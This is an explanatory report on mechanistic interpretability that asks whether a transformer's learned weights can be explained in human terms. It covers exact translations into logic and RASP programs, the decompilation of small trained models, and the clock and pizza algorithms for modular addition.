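# Whether the learned weights of a transformer can be explained in human terms

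## What weights, activations and explanations are

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Most of the computation is multiplication by fixed tables of numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them over an enormous body of text to improve the predictions. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained weights carry out, and mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe the goal as reverse engineering a model's computations into algorithms that people can understand.

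Success in explaining a transformer's weights is harder to define than it sounds. A printout of all the weights describes the model completely, but few people would call it an explanation.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up each token's vector (a list of numbers) in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

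Each layer makes two additions to the stream. With h for the stream at one position, a for the contribution of the attention heads and f for that of the MLP layer, the update is

h_new = h_old + a + f

Attention heads move information between positions. The MLP layer works on each position separately.

A head has two jobs, and separate weights for each. Its QK part sets where the head looks. For the token at position i, and for each position j up to and including i, the head computes a score from the two residual-stream vectors x_i and x_j:

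s_ij = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d_k

Here W_Q and W_K are weight matrices, and d_k is the length of the vectors they produce. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

The OV part sets what the head copies. It multiplies the vector at each position by two more weight matrices, W_V and W_O, and mixes the results in the proportions A:

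output_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V x_j)

Some of the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined complete names that are split into more than one token. In their models, " Ralph" with a space in front is a single token, but without the space the name is two tokens, "R" and "alph". Suppose a text has " Ralph" early on and has now reached "R", and suppose for simplicity that the head can attend only to these two positions. If its score is 2 for " Ralph" and 0 for "R", the exponentials are e² = 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 8.39. So " Ralph" gets 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 of the attention and "R" gets the remaining 0.12. If full attention to " Ralph" would add 3 points to the output score of "alph", and full attention to "R" would add nothing, the head adds 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 0 = 2.64 points.

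The MLP layer takes the stream after the attention step, z, and computes

f = W_out σ(W_in z + b_in) + b_out

where the b terms are constants that training also sets, and σ is a nonlinear function. A common example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without σ the whole layer would collapse into a single matrix. The nonlinearity also makes MLP layers hard to analyse, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their study because they had had much less success with them.

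After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives one output score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the example, the head's 2.64 points would multiply the probability of "alph" relative to each other token by about 14 (e^2.64 ≈ 14). Real models also encode the position of each token and rescale the stream between layers, which complicates the formulas but doesn't change this outline.

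### Weights serve all inputs, activations belong to one

In the example, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are weights. The scores, the 0.88 and the 2.64 are activations, which are numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. If " table" replaced " Ralph" in the input, the score might drop from 2 to 0. The head would then split its attention evenly and copy something else, but the weights would stay the same.

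Activations are easier to study than weights, since a researcher can run the model on chosen texts and record what happens. But any set of recordings covers very little of the model's behaviour. The one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and reads up to 1,024 at once, so it has about 10^3,699 possible inputs of full length. Olah, who once favoured considering only realistic inputs, argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal essay from 2022, that even these are far too varied to go through. In any photograph, for example, an arbitrary object could enter the frame from any side.

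A part of the network may also do one thing on the texts a researcher has looked at and something else on other texts. In most circuit studies, researchers pick one behaviour and work out what each part does on the inputs that show it. According to *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 conference paper, earlier work had found parts with different functions on different subsets of the inputs. Someone who watched the Ralph head on a thousand split names could correctly report that it completes names and still not know what it does in computer code.

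Researchers can answer some of these questions from the weights before running the model. Elhage and colleagues noticed that if a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also do the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK part links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV part links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but the head cannot link the right pairs together. This follows from the two matrices, whatever sentence the model is reading. But nobody can interpret weights entirely on their own. Olah points out that a weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so it is meaningful only to someone who knows what the two activations represent.

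### Features, circuits and tests of an explanation

Researchers usually say that an activation represents features, which are properties of the input. In an example from Rai and colleagues, a model given the token "dog" may represent "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so the model represents "animal" by adding a certain vector to the stream. It has been hard to define a feature satisfactorily. Olah wants a definition that includes a car detector and excludes a detector for "car and cat", which looks like an arbitrary mixture. But a definition based on what people find meaningful would exclude any feature that humans do not understand.

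Features often share dimensions, which makes them harder to pick out. This overlap, called superposition, lets a model represent more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it deliberately by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but it represented more than two when each was rarely active.

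Storing features in overlapping directions works well only if features that interfere with each other are rarely active together. For example, five features can be given directions spaced evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one is active at strength 1, the readings for its two neighbours are each cos 72° = 0.31, although both are absent. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, as ReLU does, removes these false signals and leaves the true feature at 0.69. But when two features 144 degrees apart are both active at strength 1, they nearly cancel, so the same steps give zero for both of them and 0.31 for the absent feature between them. Even when such collisions are rare, the overlap makes the model harder to interpret. Many researchers try to undo it with auxiliary networks such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features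 from a large dictionary.

A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that carries out a given behaviour. One early example continues repeated phrases. In the text "Mr Dursley … Mr D", one attention head records that "urs" followed "D" the first time, and a second head uses that record to predict "urs" next.

Researchers check such a claim by ablation, which means removing a part or replacing its value and seeing what changes in the output. Multiplying weight matrices together gives the strength of each direct connection from an input token to an output token. In the one-layer model with 4,096 tokens, the strongest such connection from "IN" favours the continuation "utions". That sequence never occurs in the training text, and removing the connection makes the model's predictions slightly better, even though a researcher who judged weights by size would have ranked it first.

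An explanation of a model is faithful to the extent that it matches the steps the model computes between input and output. Matching the outputs alone is not enough to make an explanation right. For example, a long table of sums and answers agrees with a pocket calculator on every line but doesn't show how the calculator adds.

### The comparison with compiled code

Programmers face a similar problem when they have a piece of software only as machine instructions, without the readable source code. Olah works out the comparison term by term. The weights correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, activations to the contents of memory, and features to variables. The comparison gives a reason for hope, because people do manage to understand large compiled programs, such as operating systems, without trying every input. They can do this because the code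 is a finite description that covers all inputs. A reverse engineer has to divide memory into variables and find out what each one means, and Olah argues that finding features is the same task and arguably the central one.

Even for ordinary software, decompilers cannot restore the names that the compiler discarded and can only partly recover the program's structure, according to *REFORGE* (2026), a study of how well language models name the functions in decompiled programs. Different source programs can also compile to the same instructions, so there may be no single correct source to recover. But a programmer did write a source program, and the machine code carries out that programmer's plan, with its variables and steps. A trained network has no programmer, and there may never have been a source in any form.

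Some networks do have a source. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a tool that compiles programs into transformer weights, so that researchers could test their methods on models whose workings they already knew. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can write the weights of small game-playing networks directly, with no training. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, and also tested whether AI agents could turn such weights back into code. They gave two agents the rules of the game Breakout and Astra's network for playing it, and told them to translate the network into Python without running it. Both succeeded within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all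 49,189 game states tested. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two of its units track which way the ball is moving, four compute where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

In a network that learns such a game by trial and error, by contrast, nearly all the weights are in use and most are small. Many tasks also have no obvious program behind them. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, but Astra could not write down as a plan what a trained network learns about them. Its network got about 50% right, while comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82% and a trained network of the same shape gets 97%.

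Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found the same divide on a larger scale. They set Astra 1,461 problems that involved building, repairing or analysing small networks. It solved all 478 in which a program had written the weights, and 241 of its 243 failures were on trained weights. But in 228 of the failures, the right answer also depended on real data, such as photographs, that Astra had not seen. On trained networks where the answer did not depend on unseen data, it failed only 6% of the time. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29 of 30 problems chosen from those on which Astra had done worst. These results show that trained weights can be analysed, but they are weak evidence about explanation, because a solver can repair or shrink a network without explaining what the network computes.

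In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model from Anthropic, the weights of small trained image classifiers as plain text, with no tools. Its arithmetic on the first and last layers was accurate, but it misidentified what one network computes, taking a network that sorts satellite images almost perfectly for one trained on animal photographs. The test covered only one model, mostly in single runs, and the result shows more about that model's ability to interpret weights than about whether the weights can be explained in human terms.

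Weights are like code in that they are a finite set of instructions that apply to every input. The comparison also implies that weights come from something shorter and clearer, which patient work could restore. This is true of Astra's Breakout network, because Astra had a plan for it, but it is a conjecture for a trained network.

### Four separate questions

The question of whether people can explain a transformer's weights combines four questions: whether an exact description exists, whether a readable one exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether it is the only one.

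An exact description is a formula or program, of any length, with the same input-output behaviour as the model. The weights and architecture together already meet that definition, so an exact description is interesting only if it translates the model into a language whose rules people already know, such as logic or ordinary program code, and comes with a proof that the translation matches the model. The proof must also state which inputs it covers. The Python versions of Astra's Breakout network match it even on boards that could never arise in play. Opus 5.5 also wrote a Breakout network, but exact rules for it exist only for boards that can arise.

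A description can capture a model's algorithm completely and still be too large for a person to understand. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues rewrote a one-layer transformer without MLP layers as tables that show how each token affects each possible next token. The tables fully described the algorithm, but just one table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries, and the researchers concluded that there is "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head". The answer to this report's question is yes if a person can follow a description of the weights and use it to predict the model's behavior on inputs that weren't used to write it. The description may sometimes be wrong, provided that someone has measured how often.

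A readable description could also exist without anyone being able to find it. To say that it can be found, we would need a method that works from the weights of an ordinary trained model without designer's notes, is practical to run to completion, and includes a check that would expose a wrong answer. The six-minute result for the Breakout network is encouraging, but that network contained a plan to find.

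Uniqueness matters because an explanation that is one of many equally good ones may not deserve much trust about what the model is doing inside. Some of the variety is harmless. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so two sets of weights can look entirely different and compute the same thing. To show that an explanation is unique, one would have to show that any other explanation that passes the same tests differs only in notation, such as the names of the features or the order of the steps. It would not be unique if another explanation predicted the model equally well and survived the same ablations, but disagreed about what a given head is for.

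## Exact translations of transformers into logic and programs

Any transformer that answers yes or no about a text has an exact description in formal logic, and transformers built like GPT-2, a language model from 2019, also have one in a small programming language. Both results depend on assumptions about the model's arithmetic, and both are proved for every input the model accepts. Readable descriptions are much rarer, and the programs described below come only from small models trained on simple tasks.

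### A sentence of logic for each transformer

First-order logic builds statements from "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀). When the statements are about a text, ∃ and ∀ range over its positions. If a(i) means "the token at position i is a", then ∃i. (a(i) ∧ b(i+1)) is true of any text that contains "ab". First-order logic cannot express that at least half of the tokens are b, so logicians add a majority quantifier, M. The formula Mi. b(i) is true if b(i) holds for at least half of the positions i, so it is true of "abb" and false of "aab".

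Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, give a sentence that is true only of texts with a run of a's and then an equally long run of b's:

Mi. a(i) ∧ Mj. b(j) ∧ ¬∃k,l. (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k)

At least half the tokens must be a, at least half must be b, and no b may come before an a. The text "aaaabbbb" passes, "aaabbbbb" fails because only three of its eight tokens are a, and "baaaabbb" fails because it starts with b.

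They prove that for every transformer classifier (a transformer with a yes-or-no output), a single sentence of this logic gives the same answer as the model on every text of every length. The theorem requires the model to use the same weights for all lengths and to work at "log precision", which means that the number of bits in each number it computes grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. An earlier theorem by Chiang and colleagues allowed only a fixed number of bits. This restricts what the model can do, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens gives each a share of 1/n, which eventually rounds to zero if the number of bits is fixed. The limit is high in practice, since one common 16-bit format allows even attention over about 100 million tokens.

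The proof also applies to a model that predicts the next token. It no longer holds once the model adds its own tokens to the text and takes them as input, as a chatbot does when it writes a long answer.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the theorem using circuits. A transformer has a fixed number of layers however long the text is, so its computation has a fixed number of stages. Each stage can be computed by threshold gates, which count the 1s among their inputs and compare the count with a set number, and the proof shows how to connect the stages into one circuit. Barrington, Immerman and Straubing showed in 1990 that circuits of this type compute exactly the functions that majority logic can define, which completes the proof.

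The translation only goes from transformers to logic, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences of the logic match no ordinary transformer. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) later proved the converse for a slightly idealised transformer that receives extra blank tokens as working space. With enough blank tokens, such transformers can compute exactly what majority logic can define.

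Merrill and Sabharwal hoped that their theorem would help people interpret models, since each part of a logical sentence is a condition on the input, as in a decision tree. But a sentence obtained through the circuits describes the model's binary arithmetic gate by gate. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) add in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that translations into logic usually create one formula for each dimension of the residual stream. The description therefore grows with the width of the model, and a single dimension generally has no meaning a person could name.

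One corollary of the theorem shows that an exact description can explain very little. For any text, the model's answer equals one binary digit of the quotient of two whole numbers. But logical formulas define those two numbers from the model and the text, so all the complexity is in the formulas.

The theorem also applies to an untrained transformer with random weights, so the existence of the logical sentence is not evidence that training produces something a person could understand.

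### Programs made of transformer parts

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a programming language that is closer than logic to the way a transformer works. Its operations correspond to attention heads and MLP layers. Tracr, the compiler mentioned above, turns RASP programs into weights.

Recovering code from weights is harder than compiling code into them. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr and trained a separate network to recover the code. On new examples, 73% of the programs it produced computed the same function as the original. But Tracr's weights are mostly zeros and arranged regularly, while ordinary training produces dense weights with no obvious structure. Thurnherr and Riesen also warned against calling the recovered code readable, since a person can need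 minutes to work out what even 5 to 12 lines of RASP do. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) instead describes a transformer modified so that, once trained, it can be automatically converted into a readable program.

Huang and colleagues work with ordinary transformers, trained in the ordinary way. Their target language is a dialect called D-RASP, for "decompiled RASP". Every program in it starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the symbol at each place in the text and the number of that place. Further variables and the final prediction come from four operations:

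- `select` compares two variables using a table of numbers and gives a score to each pair of positions, like the QK part of a head.
- `aggregate` turns the scores into fractions with softmax and uses them to average a variable over the current and earlier positions. Without any scores it takes a plain average.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, like an MLP layer.
- `project` turns a variable into output scores for the next token.

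The translation begins by writing the residual stream as a sum. Before the first layer, the stream at each position is E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the matrices of token and position vectors. Putting this sum into the formula for an attention score gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The table for the token–token term is

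Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K E

The table has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, whether the stream has 16 dimensions or 256, so the description does not depend on the model's width. Elhage and colleagues built the same type of table for their one-layer model and found the tables far too large to take in. The tasks here have at most about 150 ordinary symbols, so a table has at most about 22,500 entries and can be shown in a picture.

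Layer normalisation, the rescaling step between layers, gets in the way. It subtracts the mean x̄ of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation s, and then applies two learned constants:

(x − x̄)/s · γ + β

Because s depends on everything in the stream, the contributions can no longer be separated. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the division with almost no effect on the output, which turns the step into (x − x̄)γ′ + β. They cite an experiment by Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned trained language models to work this way with little loss of performance. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the experiment does not show that the original models satisfied the assumption.

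Given this assumption, Huang and colleagues prove that every transformer of the GPT-2 type has a D-RASP program with the same outputs, and that this program can be computed from the weights. The program's variables also determine the residual stream at every layer, so the program follows the model's intermediate steps, whereas a sentence of logic need only match its final answer.

Exact translation produces long programs because each route that information can take through the heads gets its own variable. In a model with four heads per layer, an existing variable can skip the layer or pass through any of the four heads, so one variable becomes five. Splitting the MLP layer into a separate part for each input doubles the total. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after four layers. The `select` operation needs a line for every pair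 of variables, so the number of lines grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. With four heads per layer, a one-layer model becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model becomes one of 16,201,616. By the same formula, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues prune in stages, without ever writing out the long program. They start with connections between whole heads and MLP layers, then prune individual routes, then individual `select` terms. At each stage they train a switch for every connection, rewarding closed switches and outputs close to those of the original model. A closed connection mostly passes on a learned constant instead of its usual value. Afterwards they try to replace the learned tables and functions with standard ones from a small library, such as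 "same token" or "previous position".

With pruning, the translation is no longer exact. The researchers considered a decompilation successful if the program agreed with the model on at least 90% of random test inputs. The two agree on an input if they make the same prediction at every position that counts. The researchers say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense.

Both the 56-line and the 16-million-line program belong to models trained to find the most frequent letter in a string. Both shrank to the same three lines, which in plain notation are:

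```
share = average of token over the text so far
score = 10,000 × share, for letters only
prediction = softmax(score)
```

If the input is "obro" between a start marker and a separator, it has six tokens. The average gives o a share of 2/6 and every other token a share of 1/6. The scores are then 3,333 for o and 1,667 for b and r, so softmax gives o a probability close to 1. The second line leaves out the markers, which would otherwise tie with the letter in a one-letter string. A reader can use these three lines to work out the model's answer to a new string by hand.

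Another program copies a list in which no number occurs twice. At each position, one head stores the previous number. A head in the next layer finds the position whose stored number matches the current number, and outputs the number at that position. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23, it finds the 6, because 23 came before it, and writes 6. This is the two-step pattern from the "Mr Dursley" example, known as an induction head, and it also occurs in large language models. A conventional circuit would list connections between particular positions and would work for only one input length, but the program uses the same rule for every length.

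A short program can be more complex than it looks. The standard library covered only 34% of the `select` operations in the published programs, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the functions from MLP layers. The rest are learned tables and functions that a person has to interpret from pictures. One nine-line program copies strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice. It combines the current symbol and the two before it into one variable, with a dimension for every possible triple. With 16 symbols there are 4,096 triples, so the table that compares one triple with another has more than 16 million entries. Huang and colleagues can still explain the table because it follows a regular pattern, but they had to do so in commentary outside the program.

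A snapshot of the same model from earlier in training copied just as well with a different program. It matched the two symbols separately and added up the scores, without using the table of triples. So even someone who knows the task and sees perfect performance cannot tell which program a model uses without examining its internals.

### Which models had short programs

Huang and colleagues chose their tasks to test earlier researchers' conjecture that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also succeed on longer ones. The conjecture is plausible because a short program applies one rule at every length, while a collection of special cases may stop working outside the range it came from. But nobody had yet shown that the trained models contain such programs.

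The team trained small models with one, two or four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, counting and adding, and on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For each language, the model had to name every symbol that could legally come next. The team trained the models on inputs of at most 50 tokens and tested generalisation on inputs of 51 to 150. For each task, they kept the model that did best on the longer inputs.

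The best model generalised on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method decompiled all eight of those models. The method failed on the other three tasks (repeated copying, parity and binary addition), where the best model did not generalise. For the formal languages, 14 models generalised, and the method decompiled nine of them. It also failed on all three models that did not generalise.

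Model size does not explain why the method works on some models and fails on others. A four-layer model with four heads per layer yielded the three-line program for finding the most frequent letter, but the method failed on a model of the same shape that had learned to copy lists of up to 50 tokens and got every list longer than 100 wrong. The successes also do not depend on a lucky training run. Ten models trained to find the most frequent letter, each from different random starting weights, kept seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all gave the same program.

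Ordinary training set the weights of these models, without a human-written plan like the one behind compiled code, but many of them still turned out to contain a short program. Where the program and the model agree at least 90% of the time, a person has a description that predicts the model's output on new inputs, with a measured error rate.

### What a failed decompilation means

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) writes that models which do not generalise to longer inputs "cannot be decompiled". Huang and colleagues take these failures to decompile as evidence that the models probably rely on rules of thumb that no short program captures. They concede that the method can also miss a short program that exists, for example when layer normalisation cannot be made linear, but they think this is uncommon.

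The method failed on five formal-language models that had generalised, which suggests that it misses some models with readable solutions. In all five, the linear version of layer normalisation changed the model's behaviour too much. The model for one of the languages, repetitions of "abab", scored 100% at every length. Another of the languages consists of balanced brackets nested at most three deep. The method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve, so it would be strange if only depth three required something unreadable.

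Three of these five models have a single layer with a single head. The full translation of such a model has at most 20 lines before pruning, by the researchers' formula, so length cannot have been the obstacle. A programming language that included the rescaling step might describe these models briefly. Another of the five languages consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that end with a 0 followed by zero or more 2s. Theory predicts that a close relative of D-RASP has no program for this language, so that failure may reflect a real limit of D-RASP.

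The models that did not generalise also give mixed evidence. Six of them were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but poor on inputs of more than 100. A program that matches such a model at every length has to reproduce its mistakes as well as its correct answers. When Huang and colleagues required a match only up to 50 tokens, the method succeeded on three of the six. On the other three, agreement stayed near zero with linear layer normalisation, even though the models were right almost every time. Those three are the best candidates for models with no short program, but the test still depends on the same assumption about layer normalisation.

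Repeated training runs also show that generalisation and readability do not always go together. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, the method decompiled two of ten models, although none of the ten generalised. On the task of copying strings with no repeated pair, all ten generalised and the method decompiled seven. A success is much more informative than a failure because it produces a program that anyone can check against the model, whereas a failure shows only that this method, with this language and this threshold, did not find one.

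Huang and colleagues did not try the method on a full language model, and they doubt that one could be a simple RASP program, because its training text is too varied and it has to learn grammar and knowledge of the world as well as procedures. They hope instead that language models contain short sub-programs for particular algorithmic tasks, and they cite induction heads as possible evidence. Researchers would also have to work out when the model uses a given sub-program. In these experiments the task fixed the possible inputs in advance, but a language model uses the same weights for copying, arithmetic and ordinary prose.

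## Small networks whose learned algorithm has been worked out

A D-RASP program often shows the function of an MLP layer only as a picture. Researchers studying individual small networks have gone further and written down what the neurons compute. The fullest example is a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, so it outputs the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Hours on a clock add modulo 12 in the same way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

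### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on inputs of the form "a b =", where a and b run from 0 to 112. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

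The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in the trained weights places each number on a circle and adds angles. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. The embedding matrix supplies the cosine and sine of wa and wb. The attention heads and the MLP layer then combine them using two school identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

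sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This score is highest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

With a modulus of 7 and a frequency of 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart. To add 3 and 5, the network starts from the cosine and sine of 3's angle (−0.90 and 0.43) and of 5's angle (−0.22 and −0.97). The two identities give 0.62 and 0.78, which are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1. The score of answer c is cos(2π(8−c)/7):

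| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

One frequency is enough here, but with 113 numbers on the circle, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is nearly a full turn. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and 0.008 for the wrong one. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.962), but scores −0.65 at frequency 52. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between networks.

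### How much of the network the formula covers

Nanda and colleagues checked the weights with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the embedding matrix, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. If the proposed algorithm is right, the weights from the MLP neurons to the output scores should consist of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. Subtracting those ten waves left less than 0.55% of the matrix, measured by its overall size.

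The activations were consistent with the weights. When the researchers projected the MLP activations onto the ten directions, the cosines and sines of w(a+b) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation along each direction. In the attention layer, two of the four heads multiply waves in a by waves in b, as the identities require, and the other two mainly amplify the embeddings.

Ablations gave the strongest evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) by 70%.

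The formula is still an approximation. For 79 of the 512 MLP neurons, a single frequency does not explain even 85% of the neuron's variation. The formula also leaves about 5% of the variation in the output scores unexplained. Most of this remainder is probably noise, because the loss drops when the formula's scores replace the real ones. But the drop also means that the formula describes a slightly better network than the one training produced.

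Nanda and colleagues used the explanation to track learning that the network's accuracy did not reflect. They measured the five frequencies in saved copies of the network and found that the circular algorithm grew steadily between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy jumped later, when weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed what the network had memorised. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated such measurements most completely.

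The biggest gap in the explanation was the MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues had shown its inputs and outputs, but not how neurons that only replace negative numbers with zero produce the right waves.

### The clock and the pizza

A network can learn modular addition without multiplying waves. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention. In others, the researchers fixed the attention to weight a and b equally, so the network could only average the two vectors before the MLP layer.

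The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle. Its direction depends on a+b, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. All pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so each answer has two opposite slices of the disc, like slices of a pizza. The MLP layer works out which slice the point is in. The score becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the pizza and the earlier one the clock. The two can score pairs with the same answer differently. With a modulus of 7, for example, 4+4, 3+5 and 2+6 all equal 1. At a frequency of 1, the clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three pairs, while the pizza algorithm gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. The pizza score is low when two numbers lie almost opposite each other, because their average is near the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart.

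The fixed-attention network behaved as the pizza formula predicts. When the researchers reduced its embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. With only that circle, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between a and b. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, because one circle can compensate where another is weak. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles. Changing the network's width and attention strength caused abrupt switches between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel, or used no circles at all.

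Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, then explained the MLP layer of the pizza networks. The averaged point has an angle of w(a+b)/2, and the layer has to double it. Each neuron responds to that angle with its own shift, φ, and Yip and colleagues noticed that the neuron's output weights form a wave with almost exactly twice that shift. The shifts are spread nearly evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

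∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling only by trying every input, whereas the integral explains why it happens. Yip and colleagues found the same structure in another 150 networks.

### One algorithm or two

If two networks with the same task and training data can use different algorithms, researchers may have to work out each new network's algorithm from scratch. But in 2025, overlapping groups of researchers argued in two papers that the clock and pizza algorithms are the same.

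*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both with the Chinese remainder theorem, an ancient method of identifying a number by its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each neuron in the networks responds to a set of answers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. At frequency 14 with a modulus of 113, answers 8 apart are neighbours, so a neuron at that frequency cannot separate them well. Neurons at other frequencies group the answers differently, and the right answer is the one that belongs to every group. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed to distinguish the right answer clearly grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they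 trained followed that pattern.

On this view, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one plan, as two programmers might write the same search procedure with different data structures. That is a reasonable use of the word "algorithm", but the shared plan is less informative than either formula. A reader could not predict from the plan alone that a pizza network will be less confident about 2+6 than about 4+4.

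In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in hundreds of networks. Networks with ordinary attention and networks with fixed attention both produced the disc of the pizza algorithm. So did a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In that network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons with the same frequency.

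Their theorem assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. This assumption rules out the clock algorithm, which requires products of waves, so their argument depends on how well the assumption fits real networks. The fit is good in the first layer, but McCracken and colleagues found products in the later layers of deeper transformers, and Nanda and colleagues had found them in two attention heads. A shared first step also does not explain every difference between the networks. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the right answer depends on the distance between a and b, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which low values mean heavy dependence. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network scored 0.85.

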